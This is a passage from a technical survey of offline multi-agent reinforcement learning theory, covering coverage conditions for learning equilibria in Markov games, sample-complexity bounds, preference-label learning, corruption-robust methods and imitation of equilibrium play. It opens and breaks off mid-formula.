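b_h(s,a,b)=4\sqrt{\frac{H^2\iota}{\max\{n_h(s,a,b),1\}}},\qquad \iota=\log\frac{HSAB}{\delta}.
$$

2. It makes a low and a high estimate of the total reward from taking $(a,b)$ in $s$ and continuing to the end. Here $S$ is the number of states, $\delta$ the accepted risk of error, $\hat r_h$ the recorded reward and $\hat P_h V$ the average of $V$ over the recorded next states:

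$$
\begin{aligned}
\underline Q_h&=\max\{\hat r_h+\hat P_h\underline V_{h+1}-b_h,\;0\},\\
\overline Q_h&=\min\{\hat r_h+\hat P_h\overline V_{h+1}+b_h,\;H-h+1\}.
\end{aligned}
$$

3. In each state it treats the low estimates as a matrix game, finds an equilibrium $(\underline\mu_h,\underline\nu_h)$, and keeps $\underline\mu_h$ for the max player. It does the same with the high estimates, finds $(\overline\mu_h,\overline\nu_h)$, and keeps $\overline\nu_h$ for the min player.

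4. It takes the values of these two matrix games as $\underline V_h(s)$ and $\overline V_h(s)$, and moves back one step.

The output is the pair $(\underline\mu,\overline\nu)$. For the min player, pessimism means adding the margin. Each matrix game can be solved as a linear programme, so the computation is quick.

Suppose the data for the missing-payoff game contain 10,000 rounds of each recorded pair and $\delta$ is 0.05. The margin is then about 0.08 for each recorded pair and about 8.4 for the missing one. Because 8.4 is far more than the range of payoffs, the low estimate of $x$ is 0 and the high estimate is 1. The algorithm outputs $a_1$ and $b_2$, as in the table, with a low value of 0.17 and a high value of 0.83.

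If the margins are valid, $\underline\mu$ secures at least $\underline V_1$ against any opponent, and $\overline\nu$ concedes at most $\overline V_1$. The duality gap is therefore at most $\overline V_1-\underline V_1$, which is about 0.67 here, while the true gap is 0.5. A learner can calculate this bound from its own data without knowing the equilibrium, and a large value is a sign that it may not have found one. It can't calculate $C^*$ in the same way, because $C^*$ depends on the unknown equilibrium.

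### Why the proof needs every deviation

The proof bounds each player's loss separately. For the max player, it assumes that every margin is at least as large as the error it is meant to cover, which holds with probability at least $1-\delta$.

First, $\underline V_h$ is never more than the value of $\underline\mu$ against its worst opponent. Cui and Du prove this by backward induction, starting after the last step, where both are 0. If the bound holds at step $h+1$, each entry of $\underline Q_h$ is at most the true value of taking the corresponding actions and then following $\underline\mu$ against its worst opponent. Since $\underline V_h$ is the value of $\underline\mu_h$ against its worst opponent in the matrix game $\underline Q_h$, it is at most the value of $\underline\mu$ against any opponent in the true game.

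Next, the equilibrium strategy $\mu^*$ gets at least the value of the game, $V_1^*$, against any opponent. One such opponent is $\underline\nu$, the min player's half of the equilibrium that the algorithm computed and then discarded. Writing $V_1^{\underline\mu,*}$ for the worst-case value of $\underline\mu$ at the starting state, the two facts give

$$
V_1^*-V_1^{\underline\mu,*}\;\le\;V_1^{\mu^*,\underline\nu}-\underline V_1.
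$$

The right-hand side still compares the play of two different max players, since $\underline V_1$ is the lowered value of $\underline\mu$ against $\underline\nu$. But $\underline\mu$ is a best response to $\underline\nu$ in each lowered matrix, so replacing $\underline\mu_h$ by $\mu^*_h$ there can only reduce the lowered value and make the difference larger. After that replacement, both terms follow the same pair of strategies, $\mu^*$ and $\underline\nu$. They differ at each step by at most the estimation error plus the margin the algorithm subtracted, so by at most $2b_h$. Adding up the steps gives

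$$
V_1^*-V_1^{\underline\mu,*}\;\le\;2\,\mathbb E_{\mu^*,\underline\nu}\left[\sum_{h=1}^H b_h(s_h,a_h,b_h)\right],
$$

where the expectation is over true play by $\mu^*$ against $\underline\nu$.

The learner's bound therefore depends on the uncertainty in situations that arise when the true equilibrium strategy $\mu^*$ plays against the estimated opponent $\underline\nu$. This improves on the bound for best responses in the previous section, which depended on the largest error over all the learner's own strategies. But the algorithm computes $\underline\nu$ from noisy estimates, so we can't know it in advance. To guarantee small margins, the data must cover $\mu^*$ against every possible opponent and, by the same argument for the min player, $\nu^*$ against every possible max player.

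Guaranteeing a good strategy for one player requires only that player's half of the coverage, so someone who needs a strategy for only one side can manage with less data. In the missing-payoff game with $x=0$, the data contain both replies to the equilibrium action $a_1$, and pessimism selects $a_1$ for the max player, with no exploitability. The whole gap of 0.5 comes from the min player, because the data lack one of the replies to $b_1$. With $x=1$, the min player's $b_2$ is correct, and the max player's $a_1$ accounts for the whole gap of 0.5.

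### How fast the gap shrinks

The last part of the proof turns margins into a rate. A triple $(s,a,b)$ appears about $n\,d_h^\rho(s,a,b)/H$ times in the data for its step, since each step uses only one part in $H$ of the dataset. By the definition of $C^*$, the pair $(\mu^*,\underline\nu)$ reaches a triple at most $C^*$ times as often as the data source does. Substituting both facts into the bound and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality over the $SABH$ combinations of triple and step, Cui and Du get

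$$
V_1^*-V_1^{\underline\mu,*}\le 64\sqrt{\frac{C^*SABH^5\iota^2}{n}}.
$$

The min player's loss has the same bound. Two of the five factors of $H$ under the root come from the range of possible total rewards, one from splitting the data, and two from adding up errors over $H$ steps.

A more elaborate version of the algorithm removes two of the five. The basic margin allows for next-state values that vary over their whole range at every step. The improved version instead uses a Bernstein-type bonus, which is based on their observed variance. These variances sum to at most $H^2$ along a complete play of the game, whereas the worst case at every step would give $H^3$.

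The other saving comes from splitting less of the data by step. The improved version runs the basic algorithm on a third of the dataset to get a rough value function, then uses another third, unsplit, to estimate the expected next-step value of that function. It splits only the remaining third, which it uses to estimate the small difference between the rough and final values. In a ten-step game, going from $H^5$ to $H^3$ reduces the data needed for the same guarantee by a factor of 100. The improved rate applies only once $n$ reaches about $C^*SABH^4$.

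The table gives the resulting bounds on the duality gap, leaving out constants and logarithms. In the third row, $d_m$ is the probability of the rarest triple in the data at any step.

| Setting | Bound on the gap | Best possible in the worst case? |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral coverage, basic algorithm | $\sqrt{C^*SABH^5/n}$ | No |
| Unilateral coverage, improved algorithm | $\sqrt{C^*SABH^3/n}$ | Yes in $C^*$, $S$ and $H$; open in $AB$ |
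| Uniform coverage, improved algorithm | $\sqrt{H^3/(n\,d_m)}$ | Yes |
| Unilateral coverage, players take turns, improved algorithm | $\sqrt{C^*SH^3/n}$ | Yes |

"Best possible" means that the bound matches a known lower limit. A Markov decision process is a Markov game in which one player has no choice, so every limit on what a single agent can learn also applies to games. The limit for a single agent is $\sqrt{C^*SH^3/n}$, which does not account for the factor $AB$. That factor arises because an equilibrium may require both players to mix over all their actions in every state. When players take turns, there is always a deterministic equilibrium, so only one pair of actions per state enters the sum and the factor disappears.

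### From joint actions to individual actions

Yan, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Offline Zero-Sum Markov Games*, settled the question of $AB$. They studied games that go on forever, in which a reward $t$ steps ahead counts for $\gamma^t$ of its face value. The quantity $1/(1-\gamma)$ then plays the part of the horizon. Their algorithm, VI-LCB-Game, finds strategies with a gap of about $\varepsilon$ from

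$$
N\approx\frac{C^*_{\mathrm{clipped}}\,S(A+B)}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\varepsilon^2}
$$

recorded transitions, up to a logarithmic factor. With 100 actions per player, $AB$ is 10,000 and $A+B$ is 200, so the requirement falls by a factor of 50.

Their algorithm is also simpler. It repeats pessimistic updates with a variance-based margin until the values settle, using the whole dataset each time. Reusing the data makes the estimates depend on one another, a problem Cui and Du had avoided by splitting the data. Yan and colleagues handle this in the proof with an argument that leaves out part of the data at a time. Their rate also holds at every level of accuracy, with no minimum dataset size. They report that Cui and Du independently replaced $AB$ with $A+B$ in a later paper, but with a sample size at least a factor of $H$ above the best possible.

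The clipped coefficient $C^*_{\mathrm{clipped}}$ replaces the probability in $C^*$ that a deviation reaches a triple with the smaller of that probability and $1/(S(A+B))$. If $S(A+B)$ is 100 and a deviation reaches some triple 20% of the time, a coefficient of 10 requires the triple to make up at least 2% of the data under the original definition, but only 0.1% under the clipped one. The data must still include every triple that a unilateral deviation can reach, but common triples no longer have to appear in proportion to how often they are reached. $C^*$ is at least the larger of $A$ and $B$, while the clipped coefficient can be as small as $2AB/(S(A+B))$, which is below 1 when there are many states.

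Yan and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the dataset size, which matches their formula up to a constant factor and a factor of $\log(A+B)$. With a dataset smaller than this bound, every algorithm has an expected gap of at least $\varepsilon$ in some game with the given clipped coefficient.

### When there are too many states to count

All of these bounds depend explicitly on the number of states, and the algorithms learn about each triple separately. Zhong and colleagues instead describe each triple by a vector $\phi(s,a,b)$ of $d$ known features and assume that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in these features. Data on one triple then carry information about others with similar features.

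If the learner in the missing-payoff game knew that every payoff was the sum of one number for the row and one for the column, it could work out that the missing payoff was $0.25+0.75-0.5=0.5$ and that the equilibrium was $(a_2,b_1)$, the pair that never occurs in the data. Cui and Du's theorem doesn't apply to such a learner, because neither of their two games has this additive form.

Uncertainty about a triple under this assumption is

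$$
u_h(s,a,b)=\sqrt{\phi(s,a,b)^\top\Lambda_h^{-1}\phi(s,a,b)},\qquad \Lambda_h=I+\sum_{\tau=1}^{K}\phi_h^\tau(\phi_h^\tau)^\top,
$$

where $\phi_h^\tau$ is the feature vector recorded at step $h$ of play $\tau$, out of $K$ plays. If every triple has a feature of its own, $u_h$ is simply $1/\sqrt{1+n_h(s,a,b)}$, the familiar dependence on the count. In the additive game, if each recorded pair occurs at least $n$ times, the uncertainty about the missing pair is at most $3/\sqrt{1+n}$.

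Zhong and colleagues define relative uncertainty as the largest total uncertainty that a unilateral deviation can encounter:

$$
\mathrm{RU}=\min_{(\mu^*,\nu^*)}\max\left\{\sup_\nu\,\mathbb E_{\mu^*,\nu}\sum_{h=1}^H u_h,\;\;\sup_\mu\,\mathbb E_{\mu,\nu^*}\sum_{h=1}^H u_h\right\}.
$$

Their algorithm follows the same steps as Pessimistic Nash Value Iteration, but it replaces averages with regression on the features and uses $\beta u_h$ as the margin. Its gap is at most $4\beta\,\mathrm{RU}$, where $\beta$ is proportional to $dH$ up to a logarithmic factor. When the data cover all unilateral deviations, the gap shrinks at the rate $d^{3/2}H^2/\sqrt K$.

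In the game $R_1$, relative uncertainty depends on the rarest of the five pairs in the second row or second column. The number of records for the other four does not affect the bound. A dataset of uniformly random play also works, since each of the five pairs makes up about a ninth of it. The learned strategies can therefore be much better than the play that produced the data.

This generality comes with a slower rate when there are few enough states to count. Cui and Du point out that the bound of Zhong and colleagues is then weaker than their own, because its margin ignores the observed variance.

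### What "necessary" means

Cui and Du describe unilateral coverage as the necessary and sufficient condition for solving offline zero-sum games. It is necessary in a narrower sense than coverage of the best policy is for a single agent. Their theorem concerns a class of games and shows that every algorithm fails on at least one game in that class, so learning may still be possible in some games whose data lack unilateral coverage.

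A bandit is a simple counterexample. It can be written as a game in which the min player has only one action, and unilateral coverage then requires data on every action of the max player. But a pessimistic algorithm needs data only on the best action, as the first section showed. Data on the other actions would only help to learn the min player's strategy, which is unnecessary here because the min player has no choice to make.

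For the same reason, Cui and Du's statement that no weaker assumption permits learning is too strong if taken literally. A weaker condition, which requires unilateral coverage except in games where one player has no choice, would still suffice. Their result applies to conditions that specify, in the same way for every game, which deviations from equilibrium the data must cover. Any such condition that leaves out even one deviation, by either player, allows both versions of the missing-payoff game.

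Data that lack only the max player's deviations are not enough either. Suppose $a_1$ has a payoff of 0.25 against both columns, and the data contain nothing about $a_2$, whose payoffs against $b_1$ and $b_2$ are either 0 and 1 or 1 and 0. The equilibrium is $(a_1,b_1)$ in the first game and $(a_1,b_2)$ in the second, and in each game the data lack only the max player's deviation to $a_2$. If the min player chooses $b_1$ with probability $q$, the max player can get at least $1-q$ in the first game and $q$ in the second. Both games have value 0.25, so the min player's two losses sum to at least $1-0.5=0.5$, and again one of them is at least 0.25.

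The two groups disagree about who established that unilateral coverage is necessary. Zhong and colleagues prove that for any algorithm there are a linear game and a dataset for which the expected ratio of the gap to the relative uncertainty is at least a fixed constant. They conclude that no coverage condition between equilibrium coverage and unilateral coverage is enough. Cui and Du object that this doesn't rule out every weaker condition. Their objection seems right, because the lower bound shows that no algorithm can beat relative uncertainty everywhere by more than a constant factor, but a weaker condition might exclude the games used to prove it. Zhong and colleagues note that Cui and Du's lower bound on the rate follows from the single-agent bound, while their own required a new construction for games.

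Cui and Du note in a footnote that coverage conditions are only partially ordered, so some other condition, neither weaker nor stronger than theirs, might also be impossible to relax.

None of this determines how hard a particular game is. For a single agent, one can often measure difficulty by the gap between the best action and the next best. Yan and colleagues explain that bounds for individual games are hard to prove because zero-sum games have no well-defined equivalent of this gap and may have more than one equilibrium. The 2022 bounds therefore depend on how well the data cover the worst deviation, even if a well-covered alternative would have been nearly as good for the deviating player. Bounds that take such alternatives into account followed in 2023.

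## From two players to many: joint actions, hidden information and preference labels

Pessimistic Nash Value Iteration keeps a separate margin of error for each joint action, and the number of joint actions grows quickly with the number of players. Ten players with five actions each have 50 individual actions per state, but $5^{10}$, or about 9.8 million, joint actions. The two-player bound has $AB$, the product of the players' action counts, under the square root. A direct extension to ten players would multiply all ten counts, so the data requirement would grow exponentially with the number of players. *Provably Efficient Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning via Strategy-wise Bonus* (Cui and Du, 2022) replaces the product with a sum.

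### Uncertainty about a whole strategy

A simple average illustrates this waste. If a learner wants a lower bound on the average of $k$ unknown means and divides $n$ observations evenly among them, each estimate needs a margin of about $\sqrt{k/n}$. Averaging the $k$ lowered estimates leaves the margin at $\sqrt{k/n}$. But the average of all $n$ observations is off by only about $1/\sqrt n$, because the errors in the separate estimates partly cancel. With 100 means, using separate margins therefore makes the margin on the average about ten times wider than necessary.

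The value of a mixed strategy is an average of this kind, weighted by how often the players choose each joint action. For two players with strategies $\mu$ and $\nu$ in a given state, the old and new margins are, apart from a small extra term,

$$
b^{\text{joint}}=H\sum_{a,b}\mu(a)\nu(b)\sqrt{\frac{\iota}{n(a,b)}},\qquad
b^{\text{strategy}}=H\sqrt{\iota\,\log\mathcal N\,\sum_{a,b}\frac{\mu(a)^2\nu(b)^2}{n(a,b)}},
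$$

where $n(a,b)$ is the number of records of the joint action, $H$ the horizon and $\iota$ a logarithmic term. The old margin adds up errors, while the new one adds up their squares, as one does for independent errors.

The factor $\log\mathcal N$ partly offsets this saving. It is needed because the learner picks its strategy after seeing the data, so the margins have to hold for all strategies at once. $\mathcal N$ is the number of strategies needed for every strategy to be close to one of them, and its logarithm is roughly the sum of the players' action counts. If two players mix evenly over 100 actions each and the data are spread evenly, adding squares shrinks the margin by a factor of 100, and $\log\mathcal N$ increases it by a factor of about 14. The margin is therefore about 7 times smaller overall, which reduces the data requirement 50-fold, the same saving that Yan and colleagues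 obtained by going from $AB$ to $A+B$.

### Minimising an estimated gap

With more than two players, or with payoffs that don't sum to zero, there is no max player or min player. The gap of a joint strategy $\pi$ is now the sum of what each player could gain by deviating alone. Cui and Du estimate it from above. For each candidate $\pi$ and each player $j$, they work backwards from the last step to compute a low estimate $\underline V_j(\pi)$ of the player's value and a high estimate $\overline V_j^{*}(\pi_{-j})$ of what the player could get with a best response to the others. For joint actions missing from the data, the high estimate assumes the largest possible reward. The estimated gap is

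$$
\widehat{\mathrm{Gap}}(\pi)=\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left[\overline V_j^{*}(\pi_{-j})-\underline V_j(\pi)\right],
$$

and the algorithm outputs the candidate $\hat\pi$ for which it is smallest. Cui and Du believe this was the first use of optimism in an offline learning algorithm. Its purpose here is still cautious, since it guards against deviations that might be profitable.

The guarantee follows in one line. For any candidate $\pi$,

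$$
\mathrm{Gap}(\hat\pi)\le\widehat{\mathrm{Gap}}(\hat\pi)\le\widehat{\mathrm{Gap}}(\pi)\le\mathrm{Gap}(\pi)+4mH^2S\sqrt{\frac{\hat C(\pi)\,\iota\log\mathcal N}{n}},
$$

where $S$ is the number of states and $\hat C(\pi)$ is the unilateral coefficient for $\pi$, calculated from the observed frequencies. If $\pi$ is an equilibrium, its own gap is zero, so unilateral coverage is enough for any number of players. A designer who can narrow the search to a list of candidates replaces the sum of action counts with roughly the logarithm of the list's length, and the output is then nearly as good as the best well-covered candidate on the list.

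The missing-payoff game shows how cautious this estimate is. With plentiful data on the three recorded pairs, and with $p$ and $q$ as the probabilities of $a_1$ and $b_1$, the estimated gap is

$$
0.75+0.25q-0.25p+(1-p)q.
$$

It is smallest at $p=1$ and $q=0$, which again gives $a_1$ and $b_2$, with a gap of 0.5. Even mixing has a true gap of 0.25 whatever the missing payoff is, but an estimated gap of 1. The estimate is higher because it takes the missing payoff to be 1 for the max player's possible gain and 0 for the min player's, although the payoff can't be both in the same game.

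Cui and Du describe the data requirement as linear in the number of players $m$. However, their theorem has another factor of $m$ outside the square root, which they omit from the corollary, so the requirement grows faster than linearly, though still polynomially.

The number of players can also affect the bound through the coverage coefficient. If the ten players have a deterministic equilibrium, unilateral deviations reach only 41 joint actions, and data spread evenly over those give a coefficient of 41, compared with 9.8 million for data from uniformly random play. Cui and Du mention a known result that learning an equilibrium by experiment can take exponentially many samples. Their theorem is consistent with this result because a dataset with good unilateral coverage already contains information about where the equilibrium is.

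If the coefficient refers to the data source's true frequencies, the rate also requires at least $8\log(S\prod_j A_jH/\delta)/p_{\min}$ records, where $p_{\min}$ is the probability of the rarest combination of state and joint action that the source can produce. In a one-step game with $\delta=0.05$, this minimum is about 6,300 records for data spread over the 41 joint actions. If all ten players mix evenly at equilibrium and the data come from such play, the coefficient is only 5, but the minimum is about 1.5 billion records. The method therefore avoids exponential growth mainly when the data concentrate on a few joint actions.

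The amount of computation needed depends on the type of game. For two-player zero-sum games, Cui and Du give a version that solves a separate optimisation problem for each player in each state, using a number of gradient steps roughly proportional to $n$. In general games, the estimated gap of one candidate is quick to compute, but finding the candidate with the smallest gap may require checking them all. Better statistics can't remove this difficulty, because computing even an approximate equilibrium of a general game is believed to be intractable when all the payoffs are known.

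### A counterexample with hidden information

In poker, a player can't see the opponent's cards, so they have to act the same way in all situations that look alike to them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) studied such games in *Offline Equilibrium Finding*. Their method trains a neural network on the dataset to predict the next state and the payoffs, then runs existing equilibrium algorithms inside this learned model. They prove that unilateral coverage does not guarantee that the method finds an equilibrium.

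In their example, player 1 chooses $a_1$ or $a_2$, and player 2 then chooses $b_1$ or $b_2$ without seeing player 1's choice. The equilibrium is $(a_1,b_1)$, so unilateral coverage leaves out only $(a_2,b_2)$. The following payoffs to player 1 reproduce the problem, and player 2 receives the negative of each.

| | $b_1$ | $b_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 0 | 0 |
| $a_2$ | −1 | 1 (never observed) |

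If the network predicts 0 or −1 for the missing payoff, then $(a_1,b_2)$ is also an equilibrium of the learned model, and the equilibrium algorithm may return it. In the true game, player 1 could switch to $a_2$ and win 1, so this pair has a gap of 1.

The method is at fault, because the same data are enough for a pessimistic learner. If payoffs are known to lie between −1 and 1, player 1 assumes the missing payoff is −1 and chooses $a_1$, while player 2 assumes it is 1 and chooses $b_1$, which gives the true equilibrium. Hidden information isn't the cause either, because choosing without seeing the other player's choice is equivalent to choosing simultaneously, and the 2022 theorem for Markov games covers this case. But that theorem assumes both players see the state, so it does not establish what data are enough for longer games in which the players hold different cards.

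Li and colleagues attribute the failure to the second equilibrium and argue that unilateral coverage is enough when the game represented by the data has only one. This is true of a two-player zero-sum game if each player would strictly lose by deviating from the equilibrium, because no value for the missing payoff can then create another equilibrium. It isn't true in general, because if the network wrongly predicts a high payoff for both players in the missing cell, that cell becomes a second equilibrium of the model. Li and colleagues' own method is guaranteed to work only under uniform coverage.

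Li and colleagues tested it on small games, including Kuhn poker (a three-card game in its two-player form) and Leduc hold'em, with data from equilibrium play, random play and mixtures of the two. The learned model did best with random data, while behaviour cloning, which copies the recorded actions, did best with equilibrium data. A weighted combination of the two strategies did at least as well as either in every test. However, they chose the weight by measuring exploitability in the real game, which a purely offline learner can't do.

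### Learning from preference labels

Many datasets record which of two outcomes someone preferred, but no payoffs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, asked what such data must cover when several players are involved. Each record contains two complete plays of the game, $\tau$ and $\tau'$, and one label per player. They assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which player $i$ prefers $\tau$ with probability

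$$
\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_i(\tau)-R_i(\tau'))}},
$$

where $R_i$ is the player's total reward. Equal rewards make the label a coin flip, and a difference of 1 gives the better play a 73% chance of being preferred.

Zhang and colleagues use two games to show that data on the equilibrium alone are again not enough. The max player's payoffs in these games are as follows.

| | $b_1$ | $b_2$ |
|---|---|---|
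| $a_1$ | 0.5 in both | 1, then 0 |
| $a_2$ | 0, then 1 | 0.5 in both |

The equilibrium is $(a_1,b_1)$ in the first game and $(a_2,b_2)$ in the second, and the dataset compares only these two pairs. Each pair has a payoff of 0.5 in both games, so every label is equally likely to favor either pair. As in the missing-payoff game, no output does well in both games, because the two gaps always sum to 1 and so at least one is 0.5 or more.

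With unilateral coverage, Zhang and colleagues learn each player's rewards from the labels and then minimise an estimated gap, as Cui and Du do. Like Zhong and colleagues, they describe states and joint actions by known features. Their bound reflects uncertainty about the transitions between states, which every recorded play helps to estimate, and uncertainty about rewards, which depends on how the two plays in each comparison differ. A million comparisons of nearly identical plays would therefore improve the reward estimates very little, even though they would help a lot in estimating transitions.

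The theorem needs a technical repair. Adding the same amount to every reward changes no label, so labels can only identify differences in reward. Zhang and colleagues measure uncertainty about each reward itself, which can't fall to zero. In the two games above, it stays at about 0.7 for the recorded pairs, compared with 1 for the unrecorded ones, however many comparisons there are. Taken literally, the bound therefore doesn't shrink to zero with more data. Measuring uncertainty about reward differences from a fixed reference play should fix this, because a constant added to all rewards doesn't affect whether a deviation is profitable.

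### Which datasets worked in practice

For their experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained expert agents and saved less-trained versions of them as rookies. They built four datasets of equal size from expert play, rookie play, random play and "unilateral" play, in which one rookie joined a team of experts. They simulated the preference labels with the Bradley–Terry model. In Spread, agents have to occupy separate landmarks without colliding. In Reference, each of two agents knows only the other's target and has to communicate it. In Overcooked, two cooks prepare and serve dishes over 400 steps. The table gives the average returns of their main algorithm (higher is better).

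| Dataset | Expert : unilateral : rookie : random | Spread | Reference | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversified | 1 : 1 : 1 : 1 | −21.2 | −18.9 | 238.9 |
| Mix-Unilateral | 2 : 1 : 0 : 1 | −21.0 | −18.8 | 221.8 |
| Mix-Expert | 3 : 0 : 0 : 1 | −21.0 | −18.8 | 35.3 |
| Pure-Expert | 4 : 0 : 0 : 0 | −21.0 | −29.0 | 3.4 |

Training on expert data alone worked badly in Reference and failed almost completely in Overcooked. When every play is about equally good, the labels carry little information, and in Reference the learned reward function collapsed and gave no useful signal. A second algorithm, an adaptation of batch-constrained Q-learning, produced the same pattern in Overcooked, with scores of 239, 215, 50 and 1. In Spread, the choice of dataset made almost no difference. In a fourth environment, Tag, three agents chase a fleeing one. Success there depends on precise movement, and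 the share of expert data mattered more than diversity.

Zhang and colleagues take these results as confirmation that unilateral coverage is necessary, but the evidence is limited. The agents in all four environments work as a team, including in Tag, where a fixed, pretrained program controls the fleeing agent. The experiments measure the team's return rather than any player's gain from deviating, so they don't test the theorem about equilibria directly. In Reference, adding random play to expert play helped as much as adding both random and unilateral play, which suggests that the benefit came mainly from giving the reward model bad examples to compare with good ones. Overcooked gives the best support, because replacing a third of the expert plays in Mix-Expert with unilateral ones raised the average return from 35 to 222, although results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation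 of 55 for Mix-Expert and 27 for Mix-Unilateral.

Pessimism made a large difference in some environments. Zhang and colleagues penalised actions that were rare in the dataset, which raised the return in Overcooked from 0 to 239 at the penalty strength they used. They also penalised sudden changes in predicted reward from one step to the next, which helped in Spread and Reference but not in Tag or Overcooked. The approach did not scale well in Spread. With four agents it scored −31.1 per agent, compared with −50.8 for random play, but with seven agents it scored −25.5, slightly worse than random play at −23.6.

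### Corrupted records

Preference data may also contain errors or deliberate sabotage. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, consider an attacker who sees the whole dataset and can arbitrarily change both the plays and the labels in up to a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the records. Some error then remains however large the dataset is. Leaving out the horizon, the number of features and the coverage terms, the bounds on the gap with $n$ players and $m$ records are as follows.

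| Coverage | Solution | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Nash equilibrium | $n\varepsilon^{1-o(1)}+n/\sqrt m$ |
| Unilateral | Nash equilibrium | $n\sqrt\varepsilon+n/\sqrt m+n/\sqrt{T_1}$ |
| Unilateral | Coarse correlated equilibrium | $n\sqrt\varepsilon+n/\sqrt m+n/\sqrt{T_1}+n/T_2$ |

$T_1$ and $T_2$ are numbers of optimisation steps, and the exponent $1-o(1)$ is almost 1. With 1% of the records corrupted, $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and $\sqrt\varepsilon$ is 0.1, so unilateral coverage makes the unavoidable part of the bound about ten times larger. The same square root appears in earlier results for single agents and two-player zero-sum games with incomplete coverage.

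Under uniform coverage, Nika and colleagues estimate the rewards with a corruption-robust form of logistic regression, build a range of plausible rewards around the estimate, and choose the joint strategy with the smallest estimated gap. Under unilateral coverage, they have to search for the worst rewards consistent with the data, but the data are guaranteed to cover deviations only under the true rewards. They therefore use the average difference in features between the two policies that generated the plays as an approximate search direction.

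Both algorithms for Nash equilibria are computationally intractable. The algorithm in the last row of the table has a weaker goal, a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which the players' actions may be coordinated and no player gains by opting out in advance. It runs in quasi-polynomial time, which is more than polynomial but less than exponential.

The full bound for unilateral coverage multiplies $\sqrt\varepsilon$ by $H^{5/2}d^{3/4}$, where $d$ is the number of features. With ten steps, ten features, and the constants and coverage terms set to 1, this part of the bound exceeds the largest possible gap unless the attacker controls less than about 0.13% of the records. The definition of uniform coverage also needs the repair described for Zhang and colleagues. It requires comparisons to be informative about every direction of the feature space. In these games, one direction always corresponds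 to adding a constant to all rewards, which comparisons cannot detect, so no dataset meets the condition as written.

### Copying equilibrium play

If a dataset comes from expert players who follow an equilibrium, a learner can copy them and ignore payoffs, but only in situations that the data cover. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) restates a 2024 result by Tang and colleagues, in which a learned joint strategy visits every situation exactly as often as the expert does, yet has a gap that grows in proportion to the horizon. *Learning Equilibria from Data* (2025) extends this to zero-sum games and proves that knowing exactly how the game moves between states doesn't help.

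Freihaut, Cevher and colleagues (2025), in *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data*, illustrate the problem using a three-state game. Play starts in $s_1$, where the min player alone decides whether to move to $s_2$, where the payoff is zero, or to $s_3$, where they play a version of matching pennies worth 1 to the max player at equilibrium. The min player would lose by moving to $s_3$ against an expert, so equilibrium data never include $s_3$. A max player who has learned only from those data doesn't know how to play in $s_3$, and the min player can exploit this by moving there.

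Their lower bound uses a coefficient $C_{\max}$. Suppose one player follows the expert strategy while the other plays a best response to any strategy. $C_{\max}$ is the largest ratio between how often such play reaches a state and how often that state occurs in the data. A smaller coefficient, $C(\mu^E,\nu^E)$, is defined the same way but allows only best responses to the expert strategies $\mu^E$ and $\nu^E$. In the three-state game, $C(\mu^E,\nu^E)$ is finite because no best response to an expert leads to $s_3$, while $C_{\max}$ is infinite if $s_3$ never occurs in the data.

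For any learner that can't ask the experts further questions, there is a game in which a gap of order $\varepsilon$ requires at least on the order of

$$
N=\frac{C_{\max}}{\varepsilon^2}
$$

records. The proof uses two versions of matching pennies in $s_3$ whose values differ by $\varepsilon$. Telling them apart takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ visits to $s_3$, and only about one record in $C_{\max}$ contains such a visit. If $C_{\max}$ is infinite, there are games in which the expected gap is at least $(H-1)/60$ with any amount of data, even though the smaller coefficient is finite.

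Behaviour cloning therefore recovers the equilibrium from equilibrium data only if equilibrium play visits the situations that an opponent's deviation can lead to, which also limits Li and colleagues' claim that it recovers the equilibrium from such data. When $C_{\max}$ is finite, behaviour cloning needs at most about $H^4SA_{\max}C_{\max}^2/\varepsilon^2$ records, where $A_{\max}$ is the larger of the two action counts. Freihaut and colleagues call it rate-optimal because this upper bound matches the lower bound in its dependence on $\varepsilon$, but the two bounds differ by a factor of $C_{\max}$ and by the terms for the size of the game.

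A learner that can ask the expert what to do in any state it reaches does not depend on $C_{\max}$. The first algorithm of this kind needed a number of queries proportional to $1/\varepsilon^8$. Freihaut and colleagues reduced this to $1/\varepsilon^2$ with MAIL-WARM, which first learns how to reach each state. For $\varepsilon=0.1$, ignoring other factors, this reduces the number of queries from 100 million to 100. However, this approach requires an expert who can answer questions and further play of the game, neither of which an offline learner has.

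## 2023: bounds that adapt to the policies the data cover

The 2022 guarantees depend on how well the data cover the worst-covered deviation from equilibrium, even if that deviation would obviously hurt the player who made it. *Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation* (Zhang, Bai and Jiang, 2023) proves a bound that depends on only one deviation per player, the one that makes the bound smallest. Its algorithm, Bellman-Consistent Equilibrium Learning (BCEL), can represent values with any suitable class of functions, so it also works when there are too many states to store a separate value for each.

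### Intervals from value functions that fit the data

BCEL computes a lower and an upper bound on the value of every policy it considers, using a single-agent method from *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Cheng and colleagues, 2021). The method looks for functions that could be the policy's action-value function $Q^\pi(s,a)$, the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards. Rewards $t$ steps ahead are again multiplied by $\gamma^t$, and $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible total.

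The true action-value function satisfies the Bellman equation, which equates the value of an action with its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. For any function $f$, define

$$(\mathcal T^\pi f)(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'}\left[f(s',\pi)\right],$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $f(s',\pi)$ is the average of $f$ over the actions $\pi$ takes there. The difference $f-\mathcal T^\pi f$ is the Bellman error of $f$. It is zero everywhere only if $f=Q^\pi$.

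Measuring this error from records takes some care. Suppose an action earns nothing immediately and leads equally often to a state worth 1 and a state worth 0, with no discounting. The action is worth 0.5, but each record shows either 1 or 0, so even the correct prediction has a mean squared error of 0.25. Xie and colleagues subtract the lowest mean squared error that any function in the class $\mathcal F$ can achieve on the same targets:

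$$
\begin{aligned}
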